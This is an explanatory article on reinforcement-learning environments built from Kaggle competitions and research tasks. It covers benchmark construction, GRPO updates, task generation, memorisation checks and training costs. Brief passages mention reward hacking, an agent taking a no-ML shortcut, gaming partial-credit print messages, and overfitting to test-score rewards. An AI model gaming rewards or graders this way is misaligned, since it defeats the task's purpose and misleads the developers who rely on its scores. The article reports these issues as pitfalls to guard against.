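# Reinforcement-learning environments built from machine-learning engineering and research tasks

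## What are these environments, and why train agents in them?

Reinforcement-learning environments for machine-learning work are computer tasks in which a language model builds and tests other machine-learning models and receives a numerical score for the result. Developers then use the score to adjust the language model itself, so that it learns by trial and error. The tasks imitate the work of engineers and researchers, such as cleaning a dataset, choosing a method, training a model, and finding out why it performs badly. Some come from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictor for a dataset. Others involve replicating a published paper or working on an open research problem.

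### One attempt from start to finish

*MLExpert* (Du, Shi et al., 2026) describes one attempt at a 2013 Kaggle competition on recognizing birds in audio recordings. The agent was a language model that worked over many turns by writing code, running it and reading the output. It had a description of the task, the recordings and a machine with one graphics processor, with a limit of 12 hours and 3,000 steps. It first extracted audio features and fitted decision trees to them, which gave a ROC-AUC of 0.58. ROC-AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The agent then replaced the features with the output of a neural network already trained on sound, fine-tuned a different audio network, changed the training schedule and averaged several saved copies of the network, finishing with a score of 0.964.

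In this setup, the agent can keep working after a script crashes. It gets the error log and can patch the code, return to an earlier version or drop the idea. At the end, the agent picks one solution, and a program compares its predictions with labels the agent never saw.

An attempt like this, one complete run by the agent at one task, is called a rollout. The environment is the task together with its data, tools, limits and scoring rule. *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of environments built from more than 200 Kaggle competitions. Its agents have five actions: ask for the task information, check a piece of code, execute code in full, look up the history, or reset everything. Only full execution counts as a submission and returns a score.

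The reward is the number that the model is trained to increase. It usually comes from a grader, a program that applies fixed rules, for example by measuring accuracy on hidden labels. When fixed rules aren't enough, developers use a judge, a language model that reads the attempt and scores it, typically against a rubric (a list or tree of criteria). *Apodex Discovery* (2026), which turns open-ended research problems into environments, uses both. A hidden verifier checks the agent's submission, and judges read the record of how the agent produced it.

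The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and search. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action given everything so far. *GlyphBench* (2026), a suite of games for training language models, describes the model and harness as together producing the policy, and reinforcement learning as changing only the model's weights. The choice of harness can affect results considerably. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same model, Qwen3-14B, on 22 Kaggle competitions in several harnesses. Its scores would have earned medals in two competitions with a harness called AIRA, four with ReAct and six with AIDE.

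### How a score changes the model

A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Policy-gradient methods let the model make an attempt, look at the reward, and shift the weights so that the choices made in good attempts become more probable and the choices made in bad ones less so. In the notation of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), with the advantage as the score, the update is

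$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $s_t$ for what the agent has seen up to step $t$, $a_t$ for the action it took next, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability the model gave that action. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the action turned out than average. The update makes the action more likely if $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the further $A_t$ is from zero, the stronger the update.

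Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate selected examples, often attempts by a stronger model. The reinforcement-learning formula contains no correct solution to imitate, so an agent can in principle find one that nobody demonstrated, but only if it first happens to try it.

The "average" has to come from somewhere. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without that network. The model attempts the same task $G$ times, and the advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

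$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four attempts at one competition earn rewards of 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Under the scoring rule of Zhou and colleagues, 1.0 would be a correctly formatted attempt at gold-medal level, and 0.5 one that beats the median human without reaching a medal. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.354, so the advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the gold-medal attempt more likely and the failed one less likely, and the two middling attempts contribute nothing. (These figures divide the squared deviations by four. Dividing by three, the other common convention, gives 1.22 in place of 1.41; *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimization, lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate.)

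If all four attempts fail, or all four win gold, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, however many hours of computing the attempts took. Rewards of 0.52, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.50 give exactly the same advantages as the example above, because the division removes the scale. The update is just as strong when such small gaps come from the random seed as when they reflect real skill.

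GRPO in its basic form also gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. A good diagnosis in the middle of a failed attempt therefore becomes less likely, along with the mistake that caused the failure. How much this hurts seems to depend on the setup. Zhou and colleagues apply GRPO to attempts of many turns, counting only the text that the agent wrote, and report gains. When Du and colleagues applied it to a model that had already learned from demonstrations, the medal rate (the share of competitions with a medal-level score) fell from 62.1% to 56.1%. With their own method, which gives a separate reward to the decisions leading up to each experiment, the rate rose to 72.7%.

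### Testing, searching and training

Researchers can use the same Kaggle competition to test a model, search for a good solution, or train a model, and all three uses produce scores on the same scale.

Testing measures a model's performance without changing the model. Much of this work takes its tasks from MLE-bench, a set of 75 Kaggle competitions that was originally a test. Qiang and colleagues set aside 150 competitions for training and 50 for evaluation, but their main experiments compare eight existing models.

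Search also leaves the model unchanged, but the harness has it produce many solutions and keeps the best. AIDE, for instance, arranges the solutions in a tree and saves the strongest so far. This produces a good answer to one problem, but the model starts the next problem with the same abilities. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) let Claude 3.5 Sonnet search this way for days on a leaf-classification competition, and the best solution improved only slightly.

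Training changes the model's weights. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a far smaller model, for one to three days per task on eight GPUs. Across 12 competitions it beat the prompted Claude by 22% on average, and on the leaf task it cut the error from 0.436 to 0.124. This comparison needs care because they trained the model separately on each competition, used its test score as the reward, and reported the best of 128 samples on that same competition. They also picked competitions where the untrained model could already produce something valid. The results are good evidence that changing weights can be an effective way to search for a solution to a known problem, but they don't show whether the model became better at machine learning.

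That requires test tasks that differ from the training tasks and a harness that stays the same. Zhou and colleagues meet both conditions. They trained on 848 small synthetic tasks and tested on 22 held-out Kaggle competitions. With the ReAct harness, Qwen3-14B won four medals before training and five after. With AIDE, it won six before and seven after. For this model, the better harness therefore helped at least as much as training, and the gains added up. But training did not increase the medal count of a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family, which won three with AIDE both before and after. With 22 competitions, one medal is 4.5 percentage points, so differences of one or two medals are weak evidence.

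Du and colleagues found a much larger effect. With the harness held fixed, training raised their 35-billion-parameter model's medal rate on 22 competitions from 37.9% to 72.7%, level with the larger models Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3. In a different harness, Claude Code, the rate rose from 42.4% to 69.7%, so the gain does not depend on the software used in training. This is the practical reason to train agents, since a developer pays for the training once and can then run a small model that does the work of a large one. But most of the improvement came from imitation. Supervised fine-tuning, first on general coding work and then on attempts by stronger models, supplied 24.2 of the 34.8 points. Reinforcement learning supplied the remaining 10.6, or a little over two competitions.

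### Where the reward comes from

Environments built from competitions use hidden labels and a record of human results to compute the reward. Qiang and colleagues reward an agent by its place on the human leaderboard, so a submission ranked $p$ among $N$ earns $1 - p/N$. The score is objective, and nobody has to read the code. But this requires that someone has already posed the question, collected the data and chosen the metric, which is a large part of research.

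In replication environments, the agent has to rebuild a published paper's method or reproduce its findings. The reward measures how far it got, using either a grader that compares numbers or a judge with a rubric, as in OpenAI's benchmark PaperBench. *Scientist World* (2026) comprises 1,000 environments in eight areas, all built from papers without a human in the loop. Its checks cover how faithfully each environment reproduces its paper and, where the paper has baselines, whether the reproduced method beats them. The second check is meant to leave a real gap for later methods to close, so that an agent can improve on the paper's results instead of only matching them.

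A research gym gives an agent an open problem and uses an experiment metric as the reward. In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), each task consists of a written specification, a dataset, starter code with a baseline, and an evaluation procedure that gives any submission a single score. The agent may submit several times within a fixed number of rounds. There are too few handwritten tasks for training, so a teacher model generates tasks from public datasets. A task does not need a human leaderboard or a known best answer. A high reward shows that the metric went up, but not that the agent understood why or that the idea would work on another dataset.

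Model developers mix such tasks with many others. *Avalon-M1* (2026) was trained in 147 environments, including machine-learning and scientific-research tasks that the team wrote itself. Training used 30,509 distinct tasks out of about 2.2 million. Nearly all of the environments that the team took from open sources had problems, such as incomplete task descriptions, missing reference solutions and reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

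### Why it matters whether research can be checked

Reinforcement learning has worked best where a program can check the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code with unit tests, formal logic, factual questions and games. In these fields, a developer can give a model enormous amounts of practice without anyone reading the results. If a program could check AI research equally well, the same method could train agents to improve AI systems, which would be a reason to expect that work to be automated sooner. Each improvement might then speed up the next, which Du and colleagues call recursive self-improvement and name as the goal of the field. If programs can't check research this well, agents will have to learn it from demonstrations, from fallible judges, or by carrying over skills from tasks with clean scores, and success in mathematics will be a poor guide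 to when AI research will be automated. Which case is closer to the truth is disputed, but people who build the environments have reason for caution. According to *Apodex Discovery*, building a faithful environment with a trustworthy hidden verifier is at least as hard as the research task itself, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, treats the reward as the harder thing to verify.

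## How is a Kaggle competition turned into a training environment?

A finished Kaggle competition already has a problem statement, data, a metric and a ranking of everyone who entered. But Kaggle often keeps the test labels private even after the competition ends, so there is usually no way to score new entries offline. Converting a competition into a training environment therefore mostly means building a substitute for Kaggle's scoring.

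### From competition page to scored task

Later collections largely follow the procedure developed for *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024). The OpenAI team began with 5,673 completed competitions and dropped the "Community" ones, which get less vetting. They picked 75 of the remaining 586, with at least two engineers screening each. Among other requirements, a competition needed a metric that a local program could compute, submissions in table form, and training and test data from the same distribution.

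The next step is to download the data and make a new test set. Where Kaggle had released the test labels, as in a competition on toxic comments, Chan and colleagues kept the original split. Otherwise they divided the labeled training data and usually held back 10% of it. In the 2013 bird-recording competition that Du and colleagues used as their example, Kaggle gave entrants 322 labeled recordings and tested them on 323 others. Without labels for those 323, Chan and colleagues held back 20% of the 322, about 64 recordings, leaving the agent roughly 258 to learn from. For a competition on predicting purchases at H&M, the new test set is the last seven days of the training period, and for one on lung disease, the data is split by patient, so that no patient's records appear in both the training and test sets.

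The agent gets the task description, the training data, the test inputs and usually a sample submission, but it must not have access to the test labels. MLE-Dojo, the training collection from Qiang and colleagues, stores the labels in a private directory and runs each task in its own container.

The next step is to reimplement the competition's metric. The MLE-bench team wrote a grader for each competition from the description on its web page. Some graders use standard measures such as ROC-AUC, and others need a formula specific to one field. The team checked the graders by confirming that sample submissions and gold-level submissions scored about as expected from the human leaderboard.

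A good model gets no score if its predictions are in the wrong columns. MLE-bench gives agents a checker that they can use without limit, but it only reports whether the file is valid and, if not, what is wrong with it, whereas Kaggle entrants can often submit up to five times a day and get a score each time. Agents still often failed to produce valid submissions, partly because they didn't always use the checker. With the AIDE harness, GPT-4o produced a valid submission in 54.9% of attempts and o1-preview in 82.8%.

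Finally, the grader compares the score with the competition's historical leaderboard. Many competitions have a public leaderboard, which entrants can see while they work, and a private one, which decides the result. Chan and colleagues use the private one because some entrants had overfitted to the public one. They then apply Kaggle's medal rules, which depend on the number of teams:

| Size of the field | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
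|---|---|---|---|
| up to 99 teams | best 10% | best 20% | best 40% |
| 100 to 249 teams | 10 teams | best 20% | best 40% |
| 250 to 999 teams | 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field | 50 teams | 100 teams |
| 1,000 teams or more | 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field | best 5% | best 10% |

The extra 0.2% adds one gold medal for every 500 teams. In a competition with 2,000 teams, the last gold goes to 14th place and the last bronze to 200th.

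### Time limits and current scores

The main metric for MLE-bench is the medal rate. The benchmark gives the agent up to 24 hours per competition on a machine with one mid-range GPU, so running all 75 competitions takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours. Many groups therefore run only the Lite split, which has 22 competitions and takes at most 528 GPU-hours. The team estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to each of these 22 in under two hours, excluding model training time. It estimated two to ten hours for another 38 competitions and more than ten hours for the remaining 15.

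The best result in 2024 was 16.9%, from o1-preview with AIDE. Allowing eight attempts per competition and counting the best roughly doubled it, to 34.1%. Giving GPT-4o 100 hours instead of 24 helped less, raising its result from 8.7% to 11.8%.

Scores have risen a great deal since. On the leaderboard in *mle bench*, the benchmark's code repository, Disarray reached 77.8% on the full set and 90.9% on Lite in February 2026, using four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. LoongFlow, which uses only Gemini 3 Flash, reached 62.7% and 77.3% the same month. Both entries are ticked in the "Known Leakage" column, so the gains may not all reflect skill. In the newer Lite results that Du and colleagues published in October 2026, the top score was 77.3%, or 17 of the 22 competitions, reached by GPT-5.6 Sol in their own harness and by GLM-5.3 in Claude Code. They allowed 12 hours instead of the benchmark's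 24 but used a much more powerful GPU, so the comparison with 2024 is loose. Even so, the difference in hardware can't plausibly explain the whole rise from 16.9% to 77%. In 2024, GPT-4o scored about the same with no GPU, one GPU or two.

### What training needs that a test does not

A benchmark can work with 75 tasks and a single grade at the end of each, but training needs more tasks and benefits from giving the agent feedback while it works.

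Qiang and colleagues assembled MLE-Dojo from 68 MLE-bench competitions, 74 from another benchmark, DSBench, and 75 that they collected from Kaggle. After removing duplicates, they had just over 200. They looked for tasks of moderate difficulty that many people had completed, which should reduce the number of tasks that every attempt fails. They gave all the tasks the same interface. After each action, the agent gets a structured report, which may include the program's output, the type of error, or the score of a submission.

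A score after every submission gives the agent much more to learn from than MLE-bench's valid-or-invalid message. But if those scores come from the same labels as the final one, an agent with enough submissions can fit its choices to those labels, and the final score will overstate how well the solution works on new data. Kaggle uses two leaderboards to control this risk. The harness of Du and colleagues is more cautious and requires the agent to judge its work during an attempt on a validation set that it builds from the training data.

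MLE-Dojo includes 68 MLE-bench competitions, so anyone who trains a model on the whole collection and then reports an MLE-bench score is testing it on competitions it was trained on. Du and colleagues removed the overlapping competitions, which left 134. *Sage-A1.5* (2026), which describes a model trained on similar tasks, also reports excluding everything that overlaps with the full MLE-bench set. Excluding only the 22 Lite competitions would have kept a Lite score valid, but it would have ruled out any later test on the other 53.

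### Generating tasks by the thousand

Converting competitions by hand is slow, so several groups use language models to do it. Du and colleagues started from a catalog of 11,649 Kaggle competitions. By default, their pipeline keeps only finished competitions with at least 50 teams and no more than 200 GB of data. One agent works out how the files fit together, another writes the code that splits the data and computes the score, and a validator runs the result on the real data. The validator checks for problems such as labels that are all the same and cases that appear in both the training and test sets. When a check fails, the pipeline sends the error back to the agents to fix.

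People then reviewed the 160 tasks that had passed the automated checks and removed six, just under 4%, because of faults in the labels or scoring. A faulty metric does more damage in training than in a test because the model will learn to increase whatever the metric measures, rather than just receive one misleading score.

Kaggle has a limited number of usable competitions, but it also hosts many datasets that nobody has built a competition around. *MLE-Smith* (Qiang, Zhuang et al., 2025) generates tasks from these datasets, using GPT-5 in three roles. The Brainstormer explores a dataset and proposes up to three prediction problems. It must take the labels from the data or derive them by a fixed rule. The Designer turns each proposal into a task with a split, a metric, a description, a sample submission and tests. The Refactor agent rewrites the result into a standard format.

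Each task must then pass three kinds of checks. Fixed rules confirm that the files exist and the scripts run. A language model reads the task for problems the rules can't catch, such as a description that gives away the answers. Finally, a simple coding agent attempts the task in up to ten steps, which should show that the task is solvable and that better methods earn better scores. Qiang and colleagues generated 807 tasks from 300 datasets and count 606 tasks, from 224 datasets, as fully verified.

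As a test of task quality, eight language models attempted 50 of the generated tasks, and their results correlated strongly with their results on human-designed tasks. The generated tasks therefore seem to produce much the same ranking of models as real competitions. This test only compared existing models, so it doesn't show whether a model would learn as much from training on the generated tasks.

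The largest collection so far, OpenMLE-Gym, combines both approaches. Yang, Jiang and colleagues published it in *Frontis-MA1* in July 2026 and used it to train the model of that name. The team chose 156 of its 5,758 tasks by hand from existing papers and benchmarks. Another 3,362 come from Kaggle datasets through an extended version of MLE-Smith, and 2,240 come from Kaggle competitions through a new pipeline.

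That new pipeline starts by discarding competitions whose leaderboards are too short, whose licenses or rules forbid this use, or which overlap with MLE-bench. For each of the rest it does the following:

1. It downloads the files, lists them, and samples rows from the tables. Together with Kaggle's own records of the competition, this gives a language model the material for a task description.
2. The model writes a preparation script that splits the labeled data, puts the test answers in a private folder and creates a sample submission. If the script fails, the pipeline deletes the partial output and passes the error message to the next try, up to a fixed number of tries.
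3. The model writes a metric script, and the pipeline checks it by scoring the sample submission against the private answers. Tasks that still don't yield a valid score are dropped.
4. A language model rates the finished task on five points: whether the prediction problem is a meaningful one, whether there is enough data, whether the task really uses the source files, whether the difficulty is suitable, and whether the data are free of leaks and labeling errors. Only tasks with the highest of three verdicts stay in.

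The third step is the weakest. Scoring the sample submission shows that the metric script returns a number, but a script with the wrong formula would return one too. Chan and colleagues compared their graders with the human leaderboard, which is a better test but takes more work. If faults were as common in OpenMLE-Gym as in the 160 tasks that people reviewed for Du and colleagues, more than 200 of its tasks would be faulty. This is a rough estimate, because the model that rates the tasks in step four may catch some of them.

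The collection is also narrow for its size. Classification and regression make up 87% of the tasks, and only 11% involve more than one kind of data, such as images together with tables. For copyright reasons, *Frontis-MA1* comes with complete data for 1,415 tasks and only the preparation and metric scripts for the other 4,343.

Zhou and colleagues built their tasks from synthetic data, mainly because training a model on a real Kaggle dataset slows every step of an attempt.

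### What the conversion loses or distorts

Every competition comes with its question, data and metric already chosen, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Their selection rules narrow the tasks further by requiring training and test data to come from the same distribution. This excludes many cases in which a model works well in development but fails on later data, so an agent trained on these tasks gets little practice with a common failure in machine-learning projects.

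The new test sets make comparisons with the old leaderboards less exact. In the bird competition, the agent is at a disadvantage because it has a fifth less training data than the human entrants had. Its score is also based on about 64 recordings, while theirs were based on 323. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the agent's score is a bit more than twice as noisy. In a competition on segmenting kidney images, the new test set has only three samples. This noise should partly average out over 75 competitions, but it matters more in training, where each score is the reward for a single attempt.

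Medals add another distortion, because the standard for each medal depends on the number of teams. Bronze requires beating about 60% of the field in a contest with 80 teams, but 90% in one with 2,000. In *Frontis-MA1*, the trained model won silver in the bird competition after beating 88.9% of the human entries, but only bronze in a leaf-classification competition where it beat 94.6%. An agent rewarded according to medals would earn more for the first result, although the second is better relative to the humans.

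The age of a competition also affects how fairly agents can be compared with human entrants. The bird score that Du and colleagues report relies on pretrained audio networks that didn't exist in 2013, so comparing it with the 2013 entrants' scores is somewhat unfair. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and partly address it by rating each competition's difficulty for an engineer working today, but their medal thresholds still come from the original entrants' results. Human entrants had the advantage of time, since they often had weeks to work on a competition and agents have a day or less.

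### Have the models already seen the answers?

Kaggle winners often publish their methods, and much of this material is probably in language models' training data. A model might therefore do well in a competition by remembering what won. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues found that the base version of GPT-4 had memorized part of Kaggle's well-known Titanic dataset and could recite several rows after seeing the first few.

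MLE-bench reports three checks for whether agents relied on published solutions. In one, a plagiarism detector compared the code of medal-winning submissions with the top 50 public notebooks for each competition. No submission exceeded 60% similarity, the threshold for review. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the detector matches sequences of code, so it could miss an agent that took the main idea from a winning solution and wrote its own program.

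Another check used the probability that GPT-4o's base model assigned to the text of each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. A model usually assigns higher probabilities to text it has trained on, so this served as a measure of familiarity. The agent did no better in competitions with more familiar text. That is reassuring, but famous competitions may also be harder to win, which could hide any advantage from familiarity.

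As the most direct check, the team rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove the competition's name and any mention of Kaggle. GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.5% (standard error 0.6 points) with the original descriptions and 8.4% (standard error 1.0 points) with the rewritten ones. With errors that large, the test could easily miss a drop of two points, about a quarter of the score. The team rewrote only the descriptions, so a model might still recognize a competition from its column names.

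All of this concerns models from 2024, and the two memory checks cover only GPT-4o, which won few medals. Chan and colleagues make no claim about later models. The systems that now win medals in three quarters of the competitions have had two more years of public text to learn from, including discussion of MLE-bench, so the two checks provide very little evidence about them.

Removing overlapping competitions from the training tasks, as Du and colleagues and *Frontis-MA1* both did, doesn't help here, because it has no effect on what the model read in pretraining. Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning is safer, since both versions start with the same memories. But training could also make the model better at using them. If it has read the winner's write-up, the quickest way to a high reward is to recall the method, and the agent then gets less practice at working out from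 experiments what to try next. (Deliberately exploiting the grader is a separate problem.)

This should be less of a problem for tasks generated from plain datasets, because the prediction problem is often new and there is no winning solution for the model to remember. But people also publish notebooks about Kaggle datasets, so some of the risk remains. These tasks also have no human leaderboard, so the developer can't award medals and needs another way to decide how good a score is.

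## How can an agent learn when every attempt means training a model?

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each task, so even thousands of tasks are of little use if each attempt takes hours. An agent that fixes software bugs can check its work in seconds with unit tests, but an agent in a Kaggle environment has to load the data, train a model and make predictions before it can tell how well its idea works.

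### What one training example costs

Zhou and colleagues describe the time needed for one training example as a product:

$$\text{time per example} \;\propto\; N \cdot T_{\max} \cdot c_{\text{exec}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts that GRPO compares, $T_{\max}$ is the maximum number of turns in an attempt, and $c_{\text{exec}}$ is the time needed to execute the agent's code in one turn. To measure $c_{\text{exec}}$, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash write programs for 60 MLE-bench tasks, and each execution took 196 seconds on average. Their training uses four attempts of up to 20 turns, so at that speed a single example could take 4.4 hours of execution. Running the four attempts on separate machines would cut the wait to about 65 minutes, but the turns within an attempt can't run in parallel because each depends on the output of the one before.

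Running the programs that a language model writes can also take more GPUs than training the model. In *AceGRPO*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model for two days on 16 high-end GPUs and needed 80 more GPUs, of a cheaper kind, to run its programs.

### Why training favors fast programs

Some programs take a second and others take hours. If the learner waits for the slowest program before each update, most of the machines sit idle. Many training systems are therefore asynchronous, meaning machines run programs independently and the learner updates the model as results come in. Yang and colleagues found that asynchronous training pushes the agent toward programs that finish quickly.

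Their derivation considers two programs, $x$ and $y$, that the agent might write in situation $s$. They take $\Delta t_x$ and $\Delta t_y$ seconds to run. During a training period of length $T$, the learner receives about

$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x \mid s)\, T}{\Delta t_x}, \qquad n_y \approx \frac{\pi(y \mid s)\, T}{\Delta t_y}$$

results from each. Every result moves the weights by an amount proportional to its advantage, so the total effect of program $x$ is

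$$G_x = \frac{\pi(x \mid s)\, T}{\Delta t_x}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid s)\, \hat{A}_x$$

Suppose the agent writes both programs with equal probability, and one takes 10 seconds while the other takes 1,000. In 10,000 seconds, the formula gives 500 results from the fast program and 5 from the slow one. Even if the slow program is much better, with an advantage of 1.0 against 0.1, the fast one has ten times as much influence on the update (500 × 0.1 = 50, against 5 × 1.0 = 5).

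The remedy is to multiply each result by its running time. The fast program's total becomes 50 × 10 = 500 and the slow one's 5 × 1,000 = 5,000, which is the same ratio as their advantages. In general, the update becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \Delta t_k \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)\, \hat{A}(s_k, a_k)\right]$$

The proof uses importance sampling, a standard way to correct for a sample that over-represents some cases. If results arrive with frequency proportional to $1/\Delta t$, weighting each one by $\Delta t$ gives the correct update up to a constant factor, which changes its size but not its direction. In practice, Yang and colleagues divide each running time by the batch average so that one very slow program can't cause a huge update.

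The correction is less exact in practice than in the proof. The 100-to-1 ratio assumes that each program gets a share of machine time equal to its probability. If each machine instead drew a new program whenever it finished the last one, it would complete about as many slow programs as fast ones in the long run. The published algorithm is still biased, because it can start more programs than it needs and update the model once a set number have finished. Results from slow programs then arrive late or not at all. Weighting by duration helps, but the bias no longer follows $1/\Delta t$ exactly, and no weight can correct for a program that hits the time limit and returns nothing. The slow program's contribution is also much noisier, because it comes from five results instead of 500.

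Duration weighting had a modest measured effect, improving the best solutions by 3.85% on average across tasks. In a competition on predicting which online requests for a free pizza succeed, the agent with ordinary training settled on logistic regression, which ran in under a second. With duration weighting, it went on to find slower methods such as gradient boosting, and the score rose from 0.62 to 0.67. Running times still fell during training, partly because good programs in these competitions tend to be fast.

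### Credit for a program that almost works

If the reward is only the final score, a program that crashes on its first line gets the same reward as one that trains a good model and then saves the predictions in the wrong folder. An agent built on a small model fails most of the time at first, so this reward gives it very little to learn from.

Yang and colleagues give partial credit by adding print statements to the agent's code. A second copy of the language model, which they don't train, inserts up to seven messages such as "loaded data" and "trained model" after the lines that do those things. A text search then finds the messages in the program's output. A complete failure earns −10, and each printed message adds 0.1. A program that imports packages, loads the data and then crashes earns −9.8, and one that fails while saving its predictions can earn up to −9.3. A valid submission earns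 its actual score, generally between −1 and 1.

The copy has to stay fixed because a model that inserted its own messages could learn to print them without doing the work. The agent can still write the messages into its own code, but this gains at most 0.7 points, while a valid submission gains about nine or more.

Partial credit improved the best solutions by 22.06% on average, far more than duration weighting did. Without partial credit, one training run on a plant-disease competition never produced a valid submission, and in a competition on tweets the agent settled on a shortcut that used no machine learning. The effect was probably large in large part because the model was small. A model with 3 billion parameters struggles to write a program that runs, and a larger one would need this help less.

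### A small trained model against larger prompted ones

The 22% average lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from a model trained with both methods, and the results for the 12 competitions are mixed. All the models except the trained one used the AIDE harness, and the scores are averages over three runs:

| Competition | Untrained Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, 100 hours | Trained Qwen2.5-3B |
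|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Higher is better* | | | | | |
| Insults in comments | 0.870 | none valid | none valid | none valid | 0.895 |
| Essay scoring | 0.331 | 0.777 | 0.794 | 0.759 | 0.746 |
| Pizza requests | 0.589 | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.638 | 0.663 |
| Tweet sentiment | 0.027 | none valid | 0.448 | 0.283 | 0.596 |
| Tabular, May 2022 | 0.787 | 0.939 | 0.743 | 0.883 | 0.913 |
| Tabular, December 2021 | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.645 | 0.957 | 0.951 |
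| Patent phrases | 0.065 | none valid | 0.805 | 0.588 | 0.527 |
| Plant disease | 0.628 | 0.968 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| *Lower is better* | | | | | |
| Leaf classification | 0.884 | 6.747 | 0.436 | 0.846 | 0.124 |
| Conductor properties | 0.178 | 0.166 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.059 |
| Author identification | 0.596 | 0.487 | 0.701 | 0.546 | 0.404 |
| Chatbot preferences | 11.48 | 1.269 | 2.211 | 1.451 | 1.081 |

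Yang and colleagues count wins for the trained model on eight tasks, but by these scores it beat every other model on only seven. Part of the 22% also comes from competitions where Claude's results varied widely between runs. In the December 2021 competition, for example, Claude averaged 0.645 with a standard error of 0.315, and GPT-4o scored 0.957, slightly better than the trained model.

The design helps the trained model in several ways. The team chose only tasks where the untrained model could produce a valid submission within 128 samples. That is reasonable for studying learning, since a model that never succeeds has nothing to reinforce, but it leaves out the tasks where the method would fail. The team also trained a separate copy for each competition, which took roughly 200 to 600 GPU-hours, and left training one agent on many tasks to future work.

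Reporting the best of 128 samples also raises the trained model's score. With only eight samples, it scored 0.621 on the pizza task, just below Claude. With 64 it reached 0.663, and further samples brought no improvement. AIDE often tries a few hundred solutions in a day, so the number of samples doesn't in itself make the comparison unfair. But in the MLE-bench runs used for comparison, AIDE had to choose its final solution without seeing test scores, whereas the best of the 128 samples was chosen by its test score.

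Yang and colleagues report in their preprint that they also use the test score as the reward. The agent never sees the labels, but the scores from thousands of programs can still steer it toward features and settings that happen to suit those test cases. Using half of the hidden labels for the reward and the other half for the final score would show how much this matters.

The leaf-classification result, the largest gain over Claude, depends on training the agent to improve earlier solutions, which it does in half of the training prompts. When trained only to write solutions from scratch, the model scored 0.469 on this task, no better than Claude. Across all 12 tasks, the improvement prompts added 8% on average.

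### Training on single steps

Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Agent*, reduce the number of turns in the cost formula to one. They first collect complete attempts by another agent, which runs on GPT-4o-mini. Every point in those attempts becomes a possible starting state, consisting of the task and everything that had happened so far. During reinforcement learning, the model receives one of these states, takes a single action and gets a reward for it straight away:

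$$J_{\text{step}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\,s \sim d^{\pi_e},\; a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\left[R(s,a)\right]$$

Here $d^{\pi_e}$ is the distribution of states that the other agent reached. This distribution stays fixed, so the team can build the pool once, before training starts.

An invalid action or a program error earns a reward of −1. Actions that don't edit the code, such as inspecting a file, earn 0, and so does running out of memory. A successful edit earns the change in the metric divided by the gap between the starting score and the best human score. If the starting accuracy was 0.60 and the best human reached 0.90, an edit that raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.73 earns 0.1.

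A model that keeps proposing the same small edits won't discover much from this kind of training, so Liu and colleagues begin with what they call exploration-enriched fine-tuning. A language model writes many ideas for changing the data, the model or the learning procedure, and a filter keeps a varied selection. For each demonstration, the system picks one to three of these categories in random order, draws an idea from each, and has the expert agent carry them out. Supervised fine-tuning on the resulting attempts teaches the smaller model to use the tools and to try different kinds of changes.

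The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on nine tasks and tested it on three of those and ten new ones. They report that it outperformed an agent based on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and did about as well as one based on GPT-5. Unlike the 12-competition experiment, this test included tasks the model had not practiced. But ten new tasks are a small sample, and the model was trained for this kind of work, while the general models it was compared with received only a prompt.

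### Reusing the agent's own work

A fixed pool contains another agent's mistakes and half-finished solutions, so the model being trained may get little practice with the situations it gets into itself. Cai and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *ML-Agent*, keep the single-step method but refill the pool during training.

In this method, the model writes eight candidate programs from each starting state. Executing a program is slow, but each run provides both a reward for training and a new starting state for later practice. If the program crashes, the new state contains the code and its error log, and the task is to debug it. If it works, the state contains the code and its score, and the task is to improve it.

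The pool soon fills with states that teach the model nothing, because all eight programs earn the same reward. Cai and colleagues give each state a priority based on the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards from its latest group of attempts:

$$P(x) = \mathrm{clip}(\sigma, 0, 1)\cdot \mathrm{clip}(1-\mu, 0, 1)$$

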